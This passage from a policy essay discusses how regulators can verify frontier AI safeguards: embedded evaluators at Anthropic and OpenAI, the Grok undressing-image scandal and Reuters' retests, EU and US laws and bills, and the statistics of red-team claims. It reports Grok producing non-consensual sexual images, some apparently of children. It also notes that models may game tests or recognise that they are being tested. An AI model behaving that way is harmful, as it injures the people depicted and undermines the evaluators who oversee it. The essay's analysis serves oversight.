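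| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic can't veto reports but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether monitors would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks; redactions; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
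| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of one type of training | One training run in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it can't release everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has staff in Anthropic's offices who use the company's equipment and internal tools.

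METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators explain that they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A report on safeguards could face the same redactions.

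Anthropic's reason is serious because publishing a faster way to build dangerous models could increase the danger. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

On 27 November, the chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic asking for more information about METR's report. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

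Giving outside reviewers access can correct a company's public account even when much stays secret. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version that METR read was more hesitant, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

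OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and can report which requests the company declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them.

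Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

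Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots" (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The EPA's terms for dicamba are stricter about access to staff, guaranteeing the agency open conversations with Bayer's researchers.

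*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a safeguard has never worked, because customers are relying on that safeguard in the meantime.

In the older cases, trade secrecy mostly kept evidence from the public, but the regulator could still see it. These agreements give the evidence to assessors who can criticise a company but can't order it to do anything. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what these assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That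 could pay for a lot of testing, but Accenture would also have a large business interest in its relationship with the company it evaluates.

### The sexualised images made by Grok

In early 2026, several governments had to decide whether to believe Elon Musk's company xAI when it said it had repaired a safeguard on its chatbot, Grok. Grok is built into the social network X, which in late December 2025 made it easy to edit photographs with the chatbot. Users began asking it to undress the people in the photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

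The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images posted by Grok and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not study the users' requests, so its figures don't show how many of the images were photographs of real people altered without their consent.

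| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What governments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 January | Limited image-making through Grok's account on X to paying users | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | | The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X |
| 14 January | Announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing | California's attorney general opened an investigation |
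| Mid-January | | The Philippines blocked Grok |
| 21–23 January | | The Philippines and Malaysia restored access |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opened a formal investigation |
| 1 February | | Indonesia restored access on conditions |
| 3 February | | The UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation; French prosecutors searched X's Paris office |
| 17 February | | Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry |

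The first fix let only paying users generate the harmful images, and it didn't cover the separate Grok app. The British government called this fix insulting to victims. The second fix restricted paying users as well. X also said it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where the law forbids them.

Reuters then tested whether the fixes worked. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked it to make the images sexual or humiliating. They told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request.

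The rate fell from 82% to 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was posting far fewer sexualised images than before. The public account and the private chatbot are different ways of using the same system, so counting only public posts would have made the fix look much more successful than it was.

The three governments that had blocked Grok relied mainly on what the company told them. The Philippines restored access after the company promised to remove the image-editing tools that had caused concern, and Malaysia did so after X confirmed that it had added safety measures. Indonesia restored access after X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken, but Indonesia warned that it would test those steps and block Grok again if it found new violations. None of these announcements included a measured failure rate. The Reuters tests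 took place in other countries, so they don't prove that the fixes had failed in south-east Asia, but local testers could have settled the question in a day with a few dozen requests.

Blocking gave xAI a reason to act quickly, and all three blocks ended within about three weeks. The investigations are slower. None had produced a finding by the end of February 2026, and the Irish regulator's inquiry into TikTok took more than three and a half years. But investigators can demand internal records, which might show what xAI knew about the risk before it released the editing feature.

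## Which responses would suit frontier AI

The governments that unblocked Grok relied mainly on its maker's assurances. European regulators can now demand more than assurances about the most capable models. American regulators mostly can't, though three bills in Congress would let them.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and a developer who disagrees has to make the case. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this class have had to test them, including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' files from theft.

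A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that signs must send the European Commission a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Its safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, and it must usually bring in outside evaluators. A developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies.

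The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model or order it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withholding documents or giving misleading answers is enough for a fine.

The Act requires the developer to justify its safeguards, but the Commission can order better ones only if it has a serious and substantiated concern based on an evaluation. Ireland's privacy regulator was in a similar position when it tried to stop TikTok's data transfers.

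California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer doesn't have to prove that its safeguards work, and the law gives nobody the power to block a model because the evidence is weak. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

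New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than the 15 days California generally allows, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. An earlier version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

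CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks like these. A framework can show what a company plans to do, and an audit can show whether the company did it, but neither shows whether the plan reduces harm.

No federal statute requires even that much. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House has since set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

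### The three bills in Congress

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. They differ in who tests a model and what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

The FRONTIER Act relies on government-licensed private firms called independent verification organisations. Under the July version, set out in the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), each of the largest developers would have to hire a verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The Secretary would have to justify the suspension at a hearing.

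A verifier might conclude that nobody knows whether a safeguard works, but be unable to say that a catastrophe is imminent. The July summary specifies no clear consequence for that finding, so the model would presumably stay on the market.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own duties of this kind. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had objected to the same feature in an earlier federal draft. He considered that draft the best framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in force but, as Hashim and colleagues report, contains no binding federal safety standards.

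Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, wants developers to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

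| Law or bill | What the developer must show | If the evidence is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks; those who signed the Code must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable | The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, impose fines or restrict the model |
| California's SB 53 | That it has published a framework and follows it | Fines for broken promises or misleading statements, but no power to block the model |
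| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Much the same |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Its safeguards, to a verifier it has hired | The Secretary can suspend the model only by showing an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval before release | The regulator can withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | That the model meets government standards | The Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

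Under the SAFE AI Act, who bears the burden of proof would depend largely on how the government writes the standards. A standard that requires a model to pass a particular test puts the burden on the developer. If the Secretary has to show that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the burden moves back to the government, as it did when the Fifth Circuit ruled on methylene chloride.

### What 300 failed attacks would show

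Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer announces that its safeguards blocked all 300 misuse attempts in testing, but keeps everything else about the test secret.

As with the test of the Glas age lock, a clean result only sets an upper limit, here a success rate of about 1% per attempt at 95% confidence. That limit holds only if the test attempts resembled real ones and the developer reported all of them.

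The secret details could make the result much weaker evidence. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time would still pass a 300-attempt test with no failures about 5% of the time. If the developer ran five such tests and announced only the best, it would have a 22% chance of a clean result to announce. If it fixed each weakness testers found and then repeated the same 300 attempts, it would get a perfect score however many other weaknesses remained.

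The number of testers also matters. In Gray Swan's public contests, about a quarter of participants broke a model's safeguards at least once. If the same share of skilled testers could break this model, and three of them made 100 attempts each, there would be a 42% chance that all three failed. With 30 testers, the chance that all of them failed would be about 1 in 5,600.

A regulator needs to know who tested a safeguard, how long they had, what counted as success, and what happened in every run on every version. The developer already has all of this information. Some of it could help an attacker, which is a good reason not to publish it, but the regulator should still see it.

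The regulator could respond to the claim in any of the ways that the older cases illustrate.

| Response | What it would mean for the 300-attempt claim | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral | The model goes on sale and the developer sends the details later | Any harm in the meantime |
| Time-limited approval | The model goes on sale for, say, 90 days, and renewal requires results from real use | Repeated reviews and less certainty for customers |
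| No credit | The regulator ignores the result and judges the model with its safeguards switched off | Some models with good safeguards will fail |
| Burden-shifting | The developer opens its records to the regulator or is in breach | Paperwork and a risk of leaks |
| Refusal | Nobody gets the model until the regulator accepts a better test | Lost benefits while everyone waits |
| Suspension | The model stays on sale until there is evidence that the safeguard has failed | Harm before the suspension and disruption after it |

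### Asking for the evidence later

Deferral suits AI badly, mainly because developers replace their models so quickly. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release and replace about nine models in the 24 months that European regulators allowed for the last study of hydroxyethyl starch.

A much shorter deadline would help, because the developer in the example has already run its test and could hand over the records within days. The request should also cover the safeguard and whatever model it protects, so that replacing the model doesn't end the inquiry. Even with these changes, the developer must stand to lose something if it doesn't comply, or the regulator will be in the same position as the FDA was with its drug safety programmes.

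Deferral is reasonable for harms that are common, fairly small and easy to reverse. If an AI agent sometimes books the wrong flight, a regulator can leave the product on the market and count the complaints. Deferral is unsuitable for biological weapons, because evidence of harm would come only after an attack.

### Approval with an end date

Approvals that expire suit AI better than they suit dicamba. Farmers buy their seed months ahead and can't easily change their plans, while many AI customers already expect to switch models within the year. A 90-day approval would therefore disrupt AI customers less than farmers, and it would put pressure on the developer to produce evidence.

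The hard part is deciding what evidence to ask for at renewal. Dangerous requests that the safeguard let through are so rare among ordinary ones that a search for them can easily find none. If a filter misses 50 dangerous requests a day among 100 million harmless ones, staff who read a million of that day's conversations at random have only about a 40% chance of finding any of the 50.

It would be more useful to have outside testers attack the service from ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer when. They would face the same filters, account checks and human reviewers as a real attacker. Catching and banning the testers quickly would count in the developer's favour, even if a few of their requests had succeeded.

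Developers might respond to each failure by presenting a new model with a new safeguard, as the dicamba makers did with their restrictions and TikTok did with its privacy programme. A regulator could counter this by carrying each model's record over to its successor. If the last safeguard failed within a month, the next approval should be shorter or cover fewer users until the developer shows that the new safeguard is better.

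Approval would also have to end when the developer changes the model substantially. The July FRONTIER Act requires its new regulator to define such changes within 180 days of enactment. Developers adjust their models constantly, so too broad a definition would trigger repeated reviews, while one that is too narrow would let a much more capable model keep its predecessor's approval.

### Judging the model without its safeguards

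The EPA got into trouble by assuming that chemical workers wore no respirators when it had little information on whether they did. An AI regulator wouldn't need to make a similar assumption, because it could ask for a version of the model without filters or refusal training and measure what that version can do.

A good first step in assessing the 300-attempt claim is to find out how much the model would help an attacker without its safeguards. If it gives no more help with a biological weapon than a textbook does, the regulator can set the claim aside for that danger. If it would be a serious help, a great deal depends on the safeguard, and the regulator knows how good the evidence has to be.

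Giving mitigations no credit is too harsh as a final decision for a service that the developer runs itself. Filters and account checks stop some attackers, and developers would have less reason to improve them if the regulator never counted them. This would also effectively ban the most capable models for everyone, including people the developer could vet.

This is the right rule for model files that anyone can download. A person who has the files can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, so the 300 failed attacks on the developer's own service provide almost no evidence about the released model. The developer could still claim credit for protection that is harder to remove, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. But it should have to test that claim by letting skilled people try to retrain the model and measuring what they can get it to do afterwards.

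### Making the developer prove its case

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer addresses secrecy because the regulator no longer has to show that a safeguard fails. A developer that won't explain its test to the regulator in confidence gets no benefit from the result.

Requiring developers to supply the evidence would suit frontier AI well. They hold nearly all of it and can afford to present it, unlike the small plating firms that used chromium trioxide or the small exporters that European data protection law covers. They can also produce some kinds of evidence quickly. A drug company may need years to find out whether doctors follow a rule, but an AI developer can run 3,000 more test attacks in days. If none succeeded, the highest success rate consistent with the results would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%.

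A regulator that doesn't specify the evidence it wants may get a response like TikTok's. An AI developer could submit thousands of pages on jailbreaks that testers already knew and very little about new ones. The regulator should say beforehand what the testers must be able to do, how long they will have, and how many successful jailbreaks would mean the mitigation had failed. It should also check some of the answers itself, because TikTok's paperwork didn't reveal that there was data on Chinese servers.

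Refusing approval penalizes the developer more heavily, because it earns nothing from the model until it has shown that its mitigations work. The regulator could justify this for a model that would seriously help an attacker if it had no protections, since a fine would be of little use after a biological attack. It would be excessive for most other models. A rule that blocked every new model until its developer had ruled out every possible misuse would cover thousands of harmless products and leave the regulator less time for the dangerous ones.

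The standard also has to compare a model's benefits with those of the alternatives. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model's benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A frontier model may bring in billions of dollars, and under this test that value could excuse a poor safeguard. The FDA took a better approach to flavoured e-cigarettes when it asked how much more good a flavoured product did than a safer version of it. The equivalent for AI would be to ask how much more benefit a new model offers than the one people already have, or how much more open release offers than restricted access.

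### Switching a model off

Suspension is technically easy for a model that the developer runs on its own computers. Customers who lose a new AI model for a month can usually go back to the one they used before, whereas many patients on clozapine have no substitute. Switching back may still be expensive for companies that have rebuilt their software around the new model, and the older model may have its own weaknesses.

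A bipartisan bill from July would require companies to build a way to shut a model down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Knowing when to use it is harder, because a regulator that has seen only the claim about 300 attempts has no basis for declaring an emergency. If the safeguard is failing, the developer may be the only one who could know.

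The July FRONTIER Act would make this worse by putting the expiry date on the restriction instead of the permission. A provisional suspension would end after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. These limits address a real concern by protecting companies from officials who act carelessly or for political reasons. But a developer with poor evidence could wait for the order to expire while the government tried to justify extending it.

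The developer and the regulator could balance these concerns by agreeing before release on what would trigger restrictions. For example, access for unvetted users could stop if outside testers get usable weapons instructions more than twice in a month, and resume after a repeat test. European regulators never set such a threshold for hydroxyethyl starch.

### Staged access and released files

The same evidence can justify different decisions, depending on whether the developer can withdraw a released model. The following numbers are invented and based on the assumption that harm builds up month by month.

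Suppose a new model brings $10 million of benefits a month. Its safeguard has a 10% chance of being useless, in which case misuse would cost $100 million a month. Three more months of testing would establish whether the safeguard works, at a cost of $30 million in lost benefits.

| How the developer offers the model | How long misuse lasts if the safeguard is useless | Expected harm from releasing now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
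| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On its own computers | 2 months, until someone notices and switches it off | $20 million | $30 million | Release now |
| As files anyone can download | 36 months, until the model is obsolete | $360 million | $30 million | Wait |

For the hosted model, waiting is worthwhile only if there is more than a 15% chance that the safeguard is useless. For the downloadable files, the threshold is below 1%, so a regulator would have to be more than 99% sure that the safeguard works before allowing the release. A claim about 300 attempts whose details are secret can't justify that much confidence.

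The comparison does not hold for harms that happen all at once. Switching off a hosted model after two months does not help if someone has already used it to start an epidemic. For dangers that large, a hosted model needs good evidence before release too, and in the meantime the developer can limit the danger by starting with a small group of vetted users. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

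Staged access also produces evidence, but mostly about accidents and usefulness. Vetted hospital researchers are unlikely to attempt the misuse that worries the regulator, so six months without incident would reveal little about how well the safeguard would stop criminals. The developer would still need to pay skilled people to attack it during that time. If the safeguard withstands their attacks, the developer can widen access in steps and publish the files last, if at all.

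Open release has benefits that a hosted service can't fully replace. Outside researchers can study the model freely, small companies can adapt it, and nobody can later cut off their access. These are good reasons to allow open release for the great majority of models, but weaker reasons for the few whose unprotected versions would help someone kill large numbers of people.

### Lost benefits and foreign competition

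The most common objection to strict rules is that they keep useful products from people. Delay could hold back medical research, and in cybersecurity it could leave defenders with an older model than the one attackers are using. The best reply is staged access, which delays only the dangerous abilities and only for unvetted users. It doesn't fully solve the cybersecurity problem, because a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have trouble getting approved.

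Others worry that if one country refuses a model, a foreign developer will sell something similar. The EU's rules partly address this by covering any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and an American licensing law could do the same. CSIS notes that concern about regulation's effect on AI development has led the federal government to oppose state rules.

That puts companies selling in the same market on equal terms, but it does nothing about model files that someone publishes abroad. The regulator should take into account that refusing a domestic model adds little safety if an equally capable one is already free to download. This argument is weaker for a model well ahead of anything available elsewhere, because refusing it keeps its capabilities from attackers for a while. Agreements between governments to test for the same dangers would help, although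 they are slow to negotiate and hard to enforce.

### Tests designed to be passed

A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it. People who attack AI models also change their methods, and some models show signs of recognising that they are in a test. Independent verification therefore differs from a crash test, where the concrete wall is the same every time, although *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier Trahan bill, compares the two.

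Regulators can make tests much harder to prepare for by keeping the questions private, changing them often and sending attacks through ordinary accounts.

Questions published in a law or a public guide soon become training material. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill under which the Department of Energy would have run blind evaluations and attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expected. Developers that refused to take part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day.

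A developer that fails a secret test can't easily challenge the result. The regulator could let the developer see its failed attempts afterwards and then retire those questions.

### Regulators with too few staff

Government agencies have little experience with frontier models and can't match the salaries that developers pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the capacity of the agency that runs it. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't ease this concern. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the official responsible for its rules in a single line of the definitions, but gives that official a long list of regulations to write.

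Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports private verifiers, arguing that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity than the government, which could concentrate on licensing them and handling emergencies. But the developer hires the verifier, and a firm with only a handful of possible clients has a strong incentive not to upset them. The FRONTIER Act would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on the verifiers' independence. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the verifiers and collect their fees from developers.

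The small number of developers makes the task more manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks government testing could be faster and more independent at that scale. By contrast, the European Chemicals Agency had to consider well over a thousand plating sites, and the FDA received applications for millions of e-cigarettes. An AI regulator with a hundred good staff might reasonably keep up with five companies if it left ordinary models alone.

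Legal liability could also give developers a reason to test safeguards that no official examines. The SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This works for harms such as a hacked company or a deleted database, but much less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

### Standards that nobody can yet meet

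Andrew Freedman, who runs the verification group Fathom, supports the July FRONTIER Act partly because AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than the law, according to Capitol Releases. If nobody knows how to prove that a safeguard works, requiring proof could amount to a ban. The EU's Court of Justice required the remaining uncertainty about chromium trioxide to be negligible, and no AI developer could meet that standard for jailbreaks.

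A regulator could set a more modest standard. It could require that 30 skilled testers, each with 100 hours and a large reward for success, fail to get usable help with a weapon, and that the developer detects and closes most new jailbreaks within a few days. Meeting this standard would be much better evidence that the model is safe than 300 attempts by unknown people, though not proof. The regulator could raise the standard as testing improves.

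Waiting for better standards has its own risks. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. At OpenAI's recent pace, developers could replace their models about seven times in that period. Meanwhile, developers would largely set their own standards. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups urged the Senate to have the government set them instead. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably likely to make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today.

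Developers may also fail even a modest standard for some dangers. If 30 testers can reliably get past every safeguard on a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, the problem is the safeguards, not the standard. The developer could still offer the model to vetted users, or remove the dangerous ability, while it works on a better safeguard.
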